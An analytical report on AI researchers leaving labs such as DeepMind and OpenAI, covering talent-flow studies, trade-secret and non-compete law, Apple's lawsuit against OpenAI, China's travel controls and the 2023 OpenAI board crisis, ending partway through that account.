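AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much departure counts depend on definitions. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 named authors of the AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind since it was published in 2021. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* relays a lower figure from the Financial Times, that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors of the original AlphaFold papers have left. The two counts cover different groups of authors, and they may also differ on whether moving to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company under the same parent, counts as leaving. Even Zeki's higher figure is less dramatic than it sounds, since a team that lost 11% of its members each year would lose about the same share in five years.

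### When a rival gains

A departure can slow the old project, help a rival, or do both. If the person who chose model M's training data retires, M's next version may suffer, but no rival benefits. If that person instead spends a year training a replacement and then joins a competitor, M may lose very little while the competitor gains a lot. The retirement weakens the developer's control of development, and the move to a competitor weakens its control of the capability. Nobody outside the developer obtains a copy of M in either case.

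Two large studies of talent flows looked for gains at the hiring companies. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers from almost 16,000 US employers to the companies that hired them. It also examined the sales of 3,502 publicly listed firms.

The researchers scored each hiring firm by the average share of AI workers at its AI recruits' former employers, weighted by how many recruits each employer supplied. A firm that hired three people from a company with 2% AI staff and one from a company with 10% would score 4%. The researchers then tested whether firms with higher scores sold more than others in the same industry with similar labour, capital and materials.

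They did, but the effect was small. The researchers estimated it at around 0.5%, which in their model means that doubling a firm's score is associated with about a third of one percent more in sales. They argue that this is large given that AI staff made up only about 0.2% of the workforce.

Successful firms may simply be better at attracting people from AI-intensive employers. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect a firm's sales only through whom it hires. One was how strictly the states supplying its recruits enforced non-competes, contract terms that stop people from joining a rival for a set time. The other was hiring by the recruits' previous employers. Both methods gave results in the same direction, but the researchers say that conclusive causal evidence is hard to get from such data. The first method also still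 partly reflects the firm's own choices, because it weights the states by where the firm actually hired.

The study also found that firms gained most when they hired from companies with flat hierarchies. It measured flatness as the number of employees per management level, with a maximum of 12 levels. A very large company nearly always looks flat on this measure, so the result may partly reflect the size of the previous employer.

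*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a firm's place in the whole network of job moves. It draws on about 535 million employment records and analyses moves between listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It ranks firms with PageRank, which gives a firm a high score if it attracts people from other firms with high scores.

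When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly the market value of its shares plus its net debt) was about 2.3% higher the following year, after accounting for staff numbers and assets. The link with earnings was weaker and could have been due to chance. The values of about 140 firms that had suddenly moved up the network rose by about 10% compared with similar firms that had not.

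This is better evidence than a simple comparison of companies because it tracks changes within each firm, and the matched firms had been on similar paths beforehand. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that better business prospects might attract both talented staff and investors. Higher share prices could also reflect investors' excitement about AI hiring rather than anything the recruits taught their colleagues.

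The same study found that AI talent was becoming more concentrated, with the top tenth of firms receiving 73% of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But a lead in hiring seems to be less secure in AI than elsewhere. In the United States, about 73% of the firms at the centre of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with about 91% in the network for other workers.

Neither study measured gains at OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private companies throughout, and neither measured what happened to the employers that lost staff. Both used records from Revelio Labs, so they share some weaknesses.

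### What public profiles miss

Public profiles record job titles and dates but little about what somebody knows. One "member of technical staff" might have designed a model's training data while another maintained its website. People may also update their profiles late or not at all. Zeki's figures may undercount staff for reasons like this, and Li and colleagues ended their analysis at 2022 because the database captured later job moves less well. The years they left out include most of the competition between today's leading laboratories.

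Both academic studies identified AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords. Wang and colleagues removed 135,550 people, about 9.5% of their initial list, because of false matches. For example, "CV" can mean computer vision or curriculum vitae, and "ai" is part of the French for "I have". Such a search is also likely to miss AI workers whose profiles contain no description.

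To measure what a project lost when someone left, a researcher would need to know how it would have gone if the person had stayed, and better profiles would not show that. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) points out a similar limit in comparing groups of employers, which can't reveal what the same inventor would have produced in a different job.

### When the old project slows

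When staff leave, a project can lose more than their own work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* notes that research depends on trust and on teams that work together for long periods, so frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain.

There is some evidence from other industries that staff departures set research back. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) reports that research productivity often falls when inventors leave after a takeover, partly because it takes time to rebuild their teams. But takeovers disrupt a company in many other ways, so the departures may not explain the whole decline.

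Google's departures in 2026 are a good test of what staff take with them when they leave. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's two technical co-leads, left on August 5, the day Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini 4 (The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*).

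Google's best models were already late when Dean and Vinyals left. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that the company was releasing smaller models quickly but had not yet released its flagship. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, believed that before the two left, Google had scrapped and rebuilt the base of an earlier flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, because it was poor at coding.

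On the day the staff left, FutureSearch predicted that Gemini 4 would probably arrive in June 2027 and gave a 2026 release less than a 10% chance. Google released it on October 13, 2026. Later that month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a restricted-access version first in its index of model performance.

Gemini 4 shows that a developer can lose several of its most senior people and still produce a leading model a few months later, but it doesn't show that the departures did no harm. Pre-training had begun in late July, so Dean and Vinyals were still at Google when the team made many of the important decisions. Their replacement, Kavukcuoglu, had also spent 13 years at DeepMind and started its deep learning team. Any effect of their absence may be greater in the next generation of models.

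Departures can also be a symptom of a project's problems. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) blamed Google's difficulties partly on unhappy staff, some of whom had resigned publicly. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* rejected the idea that Google would do better without its old leaders. It blamed a slow and timid culture, not Dean or Shazeer themselves, and gave the new leadership almost no chance of catching up. That prediction has held up poorly, but it is still plausible that the same frustrations slowed the work and drove people out. If so, persuading them to stay would not have fixed the project.

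FutureSearch also describes an analysis by Mike Frantzen of 157 frontier model releases and 171 personnel moves, which found that laboratories that lost more senior people went on to build better models than their peers. This is probably because everyone tries to recruit from the leading laboratories, not because departures improve models. Frantzen thinks a laboratory's lasting advantage lies in its training software and in hundreds of mid-career staff who never appear in the news. If so, losing a famous researcher may matter less than losing a large part of an ordinary team.

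It is hard to tell how much of a rival's success is due to the people it recruits. Anthropic hired a quarter of DeepMind's recent leavers and was ahead of Google in late 2026, but FutureSearch had already called it the year's top laboratory in January, so many of the recruits may have joined because it was doing well.

The start-up Mistral gained more clearly from staff departures. Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, two of the 14 people who co-wrote Meta's original Llama paper, co-founded the company, which soon published open models that competed with Meta's. By May 2025 most of the 14 had left Meta, according to Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*. Meta still had enough people and chips to continue, and had released several more generations of Llama by then. It is impossible to tell whether Llama would have been better if they had stayed.

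The AlphaFold team broke up mainly because DeepMind moved most of its members to other projects. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that the public database and prediction server are still running. DeepMind had made AlphaFold3's weights available to academic researchers in 2024, and other groups have since built their own versions. John Moult, who co-founded the competition that AlphaFold dominated, doubts that the break-up will slow the field. Outsiders could continue the work by relying on what DeepMind had published rather than on hiring its staff.

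### Making tacit knowledge explicit

A developer can reduce what it loses when people leave by recording more of what they know. Experts often find it hard to explain their own judgement, but AI may help. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) found that language models can infer some of an expert's tacit knowledge from the expert's decisions and help teach it to novices. If this works for AI research, a developer could use its records of past training decisions to teach new staff, perhaps even after the people who made those decisions have left.

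AI agents also do some of the work. Google said that long-running agents had helped speed up the development of Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fortune. A developer doesn't lose agents to resignations, and it can keep logs of what they try. Axios reports that some researchers worry their expertise will soon be worth less for this reason. Companies still pay very large sums for the few people they trust to direct the work. Google spent more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring back Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, and he left for OpenAI less than two years later.

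Documenting everything helps a developer keep its knowledge when staff leave, but it also makes that knowledge easier for a rival to copy if the documents get out. An engineer can pass on only what they remember of a training run, whereas a thorough guide to the run can be sent in an email.

DeepMind has tried to limit what competitors can learn from its papers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative AI research. Nolan reports that Zeki's researchers think this may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists who wanted to publish. If so, the restrictions encouraged some of them to join competitors. The timing fits, though higher pay elsewhere and frustration with Google's performance could also explain why people left.

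## How contracts and law restrict departing staff

A developer can use employment contracts and lawsuits to limit how former employees use their knowledge. These tools are much more effective at stopping people from using files than from using what they remember. In some places an employer can also bar former employees from working for rivals for months, but not in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered.

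### Inventions, confidences and pay

Technical staff usually sign an agreement that assigns their inventions to their employer, so someone who devises a faster training method at work can't later patent it for a new company. California lets employees keep inventions they make entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business. This exception does little for AI researchers, because almost any AI project they pursue at home will relate to that business.

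An employee's agreement to assign work to an employer normally covers only work done during the job. In *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), a federal appeals court applied California law and refused to enforce a clause that assigned a former employee's later inventions to the company.

Confidentiality terms still bar a former employee from disclosing or using the employer's private information, but not from working for a competitor. An employer can try to prevent competing work too by defining confidential information very broadly. A California court rejected this in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), where the terms would have kept a specialist in automated trading out of his whole field.

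Equity gives employees a financial reason to stay. Employers typically grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Suppose a researcher receives $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. Leaving after one year means giving up $6 million, but a rival can offer $6 million of its own shares to make up the loss. Unvested equity therefore makes employees more expensive to hire away and can delay a move until the next vesting date, but it can't prevent one.

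Non-competes and garden leave temporarily stop departing staff from working for a rival. A non-compete applies after the job ends, and the person often isn't paid while it lasts. A person on garden leave is still employed on full pay but does no work and may not start another job. Both give the developer time to finish its next model before a rival benefits from what the person knows. Garden leave is harder to impose in California, where most employees can resign without notice.

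### Where a secret ends and skill begins

An employer can bring a trade-secret claim even if the former employee never signed a confidentiality agreement. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A former employee who takes, discloses or uses it without permission breaks the law. So does a new employer that acquires or uses it and knows, or should know, that someone obtained it improperly. Rivals may still legally work out the same method independently or infer it from a product.

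This definition easily covers unpublished weights, training code and data recipes, but not the general skills people gain at work, even if they learned them on expensive training runs that their employer paid for.

An engineer who leaves the laboratory that trained model M can use their skill at interpreting noisy loss curves anywhere, but can't take the script that mixed M's training data. The laboratory may have a claim even if the engineer only remembers the exact proportions of that mixture. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), Washington's Supreme Court treated memorising a client list the same as copying it. But if the engineer has learned from ten training runs that models like M need more computer code in their data, that knowledge looks much more like skill. Courts consider how specific the information is, whether others in the field know it and whether the employee knew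 it before taking the job.

Knowledge of failed experiments, which lawyers call negative know-how, can also be a trade secret. A developer would struggle to enforce such a claim, because a former employee who steers a new team away from a bad idea leaves almost no evidence.

Some US courts have gone further and blocked a person from taking a job because the work would inevitably lead them to use a former employer's trade secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), an appeals court kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months on this basis. California's courts rejected this reasoning in 2002. Under the federal act, judges cannot stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions they place on it must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows.

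A judge can impose strict conditions when there is evidence that a departing employee took confidential files. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project, and he later joined Uber. In 2017 a federal judge in California ordered Uber to keep him away from work on lidar, the laser sensor at the centre of the dispute. The order would have let him work on other parts of Uber's self-driving cars, though lidar was the part he knew best. Uber settled during the trial in 2018 and gave Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million.

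Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* think AI companies are turning to trade secret claims because they have few other intellectual property rights in their technology. This is consistent with the doubts about whether copyright covers model weights.

### Non-competes in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in April 2024. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule that August, shortly before it was due to take effect. According to Hogan Lovells' *Competition returns to non-compete law* (2026), the court found that the agency had no power to make such rules about unfair competition and had acted arbitrarily by banning non-competes in general instead of targeting harmful ones. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, and by March 2026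 it had acted to remove the rule from the federal code (Boyle, *Restrictive covenants*, 2026).

The FTC now challenges individual employers over non-competes. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a new era of robust enforcement, but *Noncompete Agreements in 2026*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, finds little meaningful activity beyond one case against a pet cremation company and some warning letters to health-care and staffing firms. Foley & Lardner's view seems more realistic for AI developers, since neither firm describes a case against an AI developer. A bill in Congress that would ban most non-competes has not advanced since senators reintroduced it in June 2025.

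State law therefore decides most cases. The table, based mainly on Foley & Lardner's survey, shows how much it varies.

| State | Non-competes for technical staff in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| California | Void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business; employees can sue an employer that tries to enforce one |
| Washington | Allowed above an income threshold, for up to 18 months, until a ban takes effect on June 30, 2027 |
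| New York | Enforceable if reasonable; the main exception covers broadcast staff |
| Texas | Enforceable if reasonable; the main exception covers health workers |
| Florida | Enforceable for up to four years, with extra help for employers of high earners |

Florida has moved furthest towards favoring employers. Its CHOICE Act, in force since July 1, 2025, covers people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county, which would include almost any AI researcher. Courts must presume that a non-compete under the act is valid unless the employee proves otherwise, and a judge can issue a preliminary injunction to keep the employee out of the new job while the case continues. The act allows non-competes to last up to four years, which is a long time in AI. A researcher bound for four years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could not join a competitor until late 2026.

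Washington State's ban on non-competes matters more to today's leading companies because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. It will cancel existing non-competes as well as prevent new ones. By October 1, 2027, employers must tell current and former staff with unexpired non-competes that the agreements no longer apply. Employers can still use confidentiality terms and limited bans on soliciting customers or colleagues.

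The Washington law also covers financial penalties for competing. According to Boyle, it treats a contract as a non-compete if the contract makes people repay or forfeit pay or benefits because they take up a lawful job or business. A company could not get around the ban by cancelling a former employee's vested shares because they joined a rival. Ordinary vesting will probably remain legal, because people lose their unvested shares when they leave for any reason, even to retire.

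Developers with staff in several states may argue over which state's law applies to a non-compete. Since 2024, California law has treated non-competes as void no matter where or when the employee signed them. But a Florida court may not accept that California can void a Florida contract, so if a researcher moves from Miami to San Francisco, the result could depend on which state's court rules first.

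### Garden leave at DeepMind

English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. They don't require the employer to prove that the departing employee took anything. British employers also commonly use long notice periods, during which they can send someone home on full pay.

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses non-competes for some of its British staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that these agreements lasted six months for some researchers and engineers who worked on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers. DeepMind continued to pay some of these people during the non-compete period. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

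A six-month wait before joining a rival can be longer than the main stages of making a model. Google released Gemini 4 less than three months after pre-training began, so someone who left at the start and waited six months couldn't have helped a rival until more than three months after the release. Much of their knowledge of earlier models would also have become dated. They would have kept more of their general skill, despite missing half a year of practice.

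The terms evidently haven't kept everyone at DeepMind, since many people who left recently joined rivals. They may also have deterred some people from joining. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged people not to sign such contracts and said that DeepMind staff regularly contacted him in despair about them.

British governments have considered restricting non-compete clauses. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed limiting them to three months but did not pass legislation. In November 2025 the Labour government consulted on a wider set of options, including a cap on how long the clauses can last, a ban for people paid below a salary threshold and a complete ban.

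Capping only non-competes might make less difference to DeepMind than it appears. The 2023 proposal would not have changed the rules on paid notice periods and garden leave, so a developer that could afford to pay staff who weren't working could have replaced a long non-compete with a longer notice period, though a start-up would find this much harder.

### How much non-competes slow people down

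Michigan provided an unusually good test of whether non-competes keep people in their jobs. The state had banned them since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature passed a new competition law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Employers could then enforce non-competes even though nobody had lobbied for the change.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to follow inventors from one employer to another. They compared Michigan, which had begun enforcing non-competes, with states that still didn't, and accounted for changes in the car industry, which dominates Michigan's economy. The rate at which Michigan's inventors changed jobs fell about 8% relative to the other states, and it fell most for those with specialised skills, who had fewer other places to use them.

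This is good evidence about cause, because the legislature doesn't seem to have changed the law in response to the job market. But patent records show only some job moves. An inventor who joined a rival and never patented again would not appear to have moved, and many AI researchers rarely file patents.

A later study, *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015), found that the change in Michigan's law also drove inventors, especially the more productive ones, to states that didn't enforce non-competes. Employers in Michigan might thus have lost fewer people to local competitors while the state lost some of its best inventors.

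The comparison between Silicon Valley and Boston is more famous but less conclusive. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers could take ideas from firm to firm. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). Using monthly government survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry, they found that those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average.

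Men in other Californian computer clusters also moved unusually often, which suggests that state law contributed. Outside the computer industry, however, Californians did not change jobs more often than people elsewhere. California's ban on enforcing non-compete agreements may have allowed people to move without giving them a reason to. In the computer industry, they had a reason because new firms kept appearing nearby and offering engineers something better.

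Hawaii later banned non-competes for technology workers only. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that these workers changed jobs about 11% more often after the ban and that pay for new hires rose by about 4%. Hawaii's technology industry is small and far from any other, so the figures may not apply to San Francisco, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the evidence from Michigan.

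All of these effects are modest. Most people in Michigan who would have changed employers under the pre-1985 rules apparently still did so afterwards. A non-compete is therefore unlikely to keep a developer's team together for years, especially when a rival can pay someone to wait until it expires. Non-competes may also deter people when they are unenforceable. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara found that people with non-competes were less likely to move to competitors even in states that didn't enforce the contracts, partly because many believed that their employer could sue.

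The *OECD Employment Outlook 2026* found that non-competes extend far beyond staff with access to trade secrets, including to low-wage jobs, according to Hines (2026), in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*. Lawmakers who restrict non-competes are often trying to help workers without such access, but a general ban also frees the AI researchers for whom the case for a non-compete is strongest.

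### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used equity to stop former staff from criticising it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to disparage it, or if they signed and then broke that promise. They also had to keep the agreement secret.

The threat was more powerful because OpenAI was a private company, and staff could sell their equity only when OpenAI organised a sale. According to Piper, the company could also exclude former staff from those sales, which would have left them with no way to sell.

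Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign away his right to criticise the company after leaving. He said the equity he put at risk by refusing made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision allowing it to. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company this power. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms.

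The OpenAI agreements didn't stop anyone from joining a competitor, so they did nothing to protect the company's technical lead. But they could have helped the company keep control of the project's direction. If staff resign because they think a model is unsafe but can't say so, customers, regulators and remaining colleagues are less likely to press the company to change course.

Washington's new law would probably not prohibit such an agreement, because the penalty in it was for criticism, not for taking another job. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers of frontier models from using contracts to stop staff who work on safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It does not give those staff a general right to criticise the company in public.

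### What xAI could not show

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of obtaining trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on June 15, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to misappropriate xAI's trade secrets.

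xAI had already rewritten its complaint once. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the new version still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. Lin did not let xAI try again. She dismissed the case before a trial, so the ruling doesn't establish what any of the former employees did or didn't take.

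The case shows that a company may have a strong claim against an engineer who copies files and then accepts a job elsewhere, but a much weaker one against the new employer. To win against the new employer, the old employer also needs facts that connect that company to the files. Those facts are usually in the new employer's messages and computers, which the old employer can't normally search until a judge lets the case proceed.

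### Apple against OpenAI

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI; io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought; and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) makes claims under federal trade-secret law and alleges that the two men broke agreements they had signed at Apple. The dispute concerns consumer devices, but the same law would apply to a departing employee who had trained AI models.

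Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) summarises a court order setting out Apple's allegations, which go beyond copied files. Apple alleges that Tan and Liu used its confidential information to help develop OpenAI's hardware and to learn more from Apple employees during job interviews. It also alleges that they coached new recruits on avoiding scrutiny when leaving Apple. In August, Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

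OpenAI and the two men deny the claims. In *Apple is getting this wrong*, OpenAI says it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. It also argues that Apple built the case on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left.

Before asking for an injunction, Apple requested five promises from OpenAI. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI agreed to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, to halt any continuing use or disclosure, and to preserve evidence. It did not agree to let Apple's experts inspect devices and accounts, or to search its own systems for Apple's information. A company can easily promise not to use a competitor's secrets if it believes it has none. An inspection could show that this belief is wrong, and could also expose OpenAI's plans to a competitor.

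On October 13 Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to answer some of Apple's requests for evidence quickly. These requests covered copies of devices that the defendants had already collected, guides OpenAI used to interview Apple staff for its hardware group, and some of Liu's messages. Davila also allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and another person under oath. He refused at that stage to order OpenAI to hand over all its research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and he postponed other requests because Apple had defined its information too vaguely.

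The experts reached different conclusions about Liu's devices. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple's expert concluded that Liu used a file containing an Apple trade secret in March 2026, after leaving the company. The defence's expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Both could be right, since Liu might have opened a file without giving it to an AI system. Davila declined to weigh their competing findings about whether anyone had deleted evidence.

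At a hearing the next day, the judge indicated that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple's injunction (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued. It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Late that month, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices (AppleInsider, 2026, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*).

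OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27, claiming that a man who left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple took confidential information about an unreleased device and future hardware plans. In October, OpenAI had alleged that he sent more than 100 files to personal accounts. Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's secrets. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that Apple's investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information by October.

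OpenAI also accuses Apple of setting a trap for departing staff by encouraging them to work on personal devices and accounts, then making it difficult to separate their own files from the company's when they resign. Apple could then accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, according to the counterclaim quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple replies that its case concerns deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident.

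No court has decided whether OpenAI used Apple's secrets, whether all the information qualifies as secret or whether OpenAI's counterclaims are true. Apple said in November that the court had ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's information, but the October reports describe a voluntary agreement. Judges often turn such agreements into orders, which may explain the difference. The trial on Apple's claims is due to begin on July 19, 2027.

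Even without a verdict, Apple's lawsuit means OpenAI has to preserve evidence, let Apple question its staff and worry about which ideas in its device Apple might claim. That could slow the project and make other Apple engineers hesitate to leave. But OpenAI says 400 people have already moved there from Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), and nothing in the case so far stops them from working at OpenAI.

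A case against one person can end much faster. In March 2026 Apple settled a separate case in a California state court against another former employee, also named Liu. He returned its confidential information and paid damages, according to the *[Proposed] Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026). The settlement couldn't recover anything he remembered.

### China's controls on people

China's labour contract law also lets employers impose non-competes of up to two years on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, as long as the employer pays them during that time. The government controls whether some AI staff can leave the country.

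China requires people doing advanced AI work that it considers strategically important to get official approval before they travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report described in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). The restrictions cover founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China has long held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives at state-owned firms, but extending such controls to AI staff at private companies is new. The government has not made clear which jobs or levels of seniority the new restrictions cover.

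Chinese authorities have stopped some AI founders from leaving the country. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In March 2026 officials summoned two of its co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules. The officials then told the two men, who live in Singapore, that they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the government demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

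China can also restrict what technical staff do for foreign organisations. Its rules on technology exports cover technical services as well as patents and trade secrets. A company that sends engineers abroad to teach a restricted technology may therefore need a licence, even if the engineers bring no documents. These rules restrict the transfer of tacit knowledge more directly than US trade-secret law does, because the government doesn't have to prove that anyone took a secret.

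In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. If the draft becomes law, anyone abroad will still be able to download the open weights that Alibaba and DeepSeek have published, while some of the people who trained those models need permission to travel. This combination would suit a government that wants Chinese models to spread but wants to keep the ability to make better ones at home.

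A travel restriction helps an individual Chinese developer much less, because it may keep an Alibaba researcher from joining a laboratory in California but doesn't prevent a move to a competitor in Beijing. It may also encourage ambitious researchers to leave before they become important enough to need permission, or to stay abroad after their studies. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

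## When staff leave or threaten to leave as a group

When one researcher resigns, a developer can usually share out the work and hire a replacement. If most of the staff resign at once, hardly anyone remains to do the work or teach newcomers. A large group can therefore make the leaders reverse a decision just by threatening to leave, which a single person can rarely do.

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining to try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go. But leaders have more reason to listen to people who could easily leave. A group that threatens to resign unless it gets its way uses the possibility of exit to strengthen its voice. OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023,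 after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### Five days at OpenAI

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI at the time and could dismiss the chief executive. Neither the staff nor Microsoft, the largest investor, had a vote.

Many details of the crisis come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. GeekWire reconstructed Microsoft's role in the crisis from more than 200 documents. Many were exhibits that Musk's side chose to support his claims, so messages that would help OpenAI or Microsoft may be missing.

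Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had written a memo about Altman at the request of other directors. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), it accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AI safely. Another director, Helen Toner, testified that no single event had led to the dismissal and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his own testimony, Altman rejected the accusation of dishonesty.

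At noon on Friday, November 17, the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman told him, then immediately announced it in a blog post. They had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive, only the night before. Murati told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers resigned that night.

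By Saturday many employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board heard the two men were phoning staff and calling the dismissal "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. That evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent word that his lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

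Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which could have put its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Drew, a reporter at The Information, writes that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic also raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

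The staff letter appeared on Monday. Its signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to UC Today's *Over 700 of OpenAI’s 770 Workers Say They’ll Follow Sam Altman*. UC Today also reports that staff drafted the letter over the weekend, before the board appointed Shear, but they must have finished it later because it refers to the Microsoft subsidiary as "newly announced".

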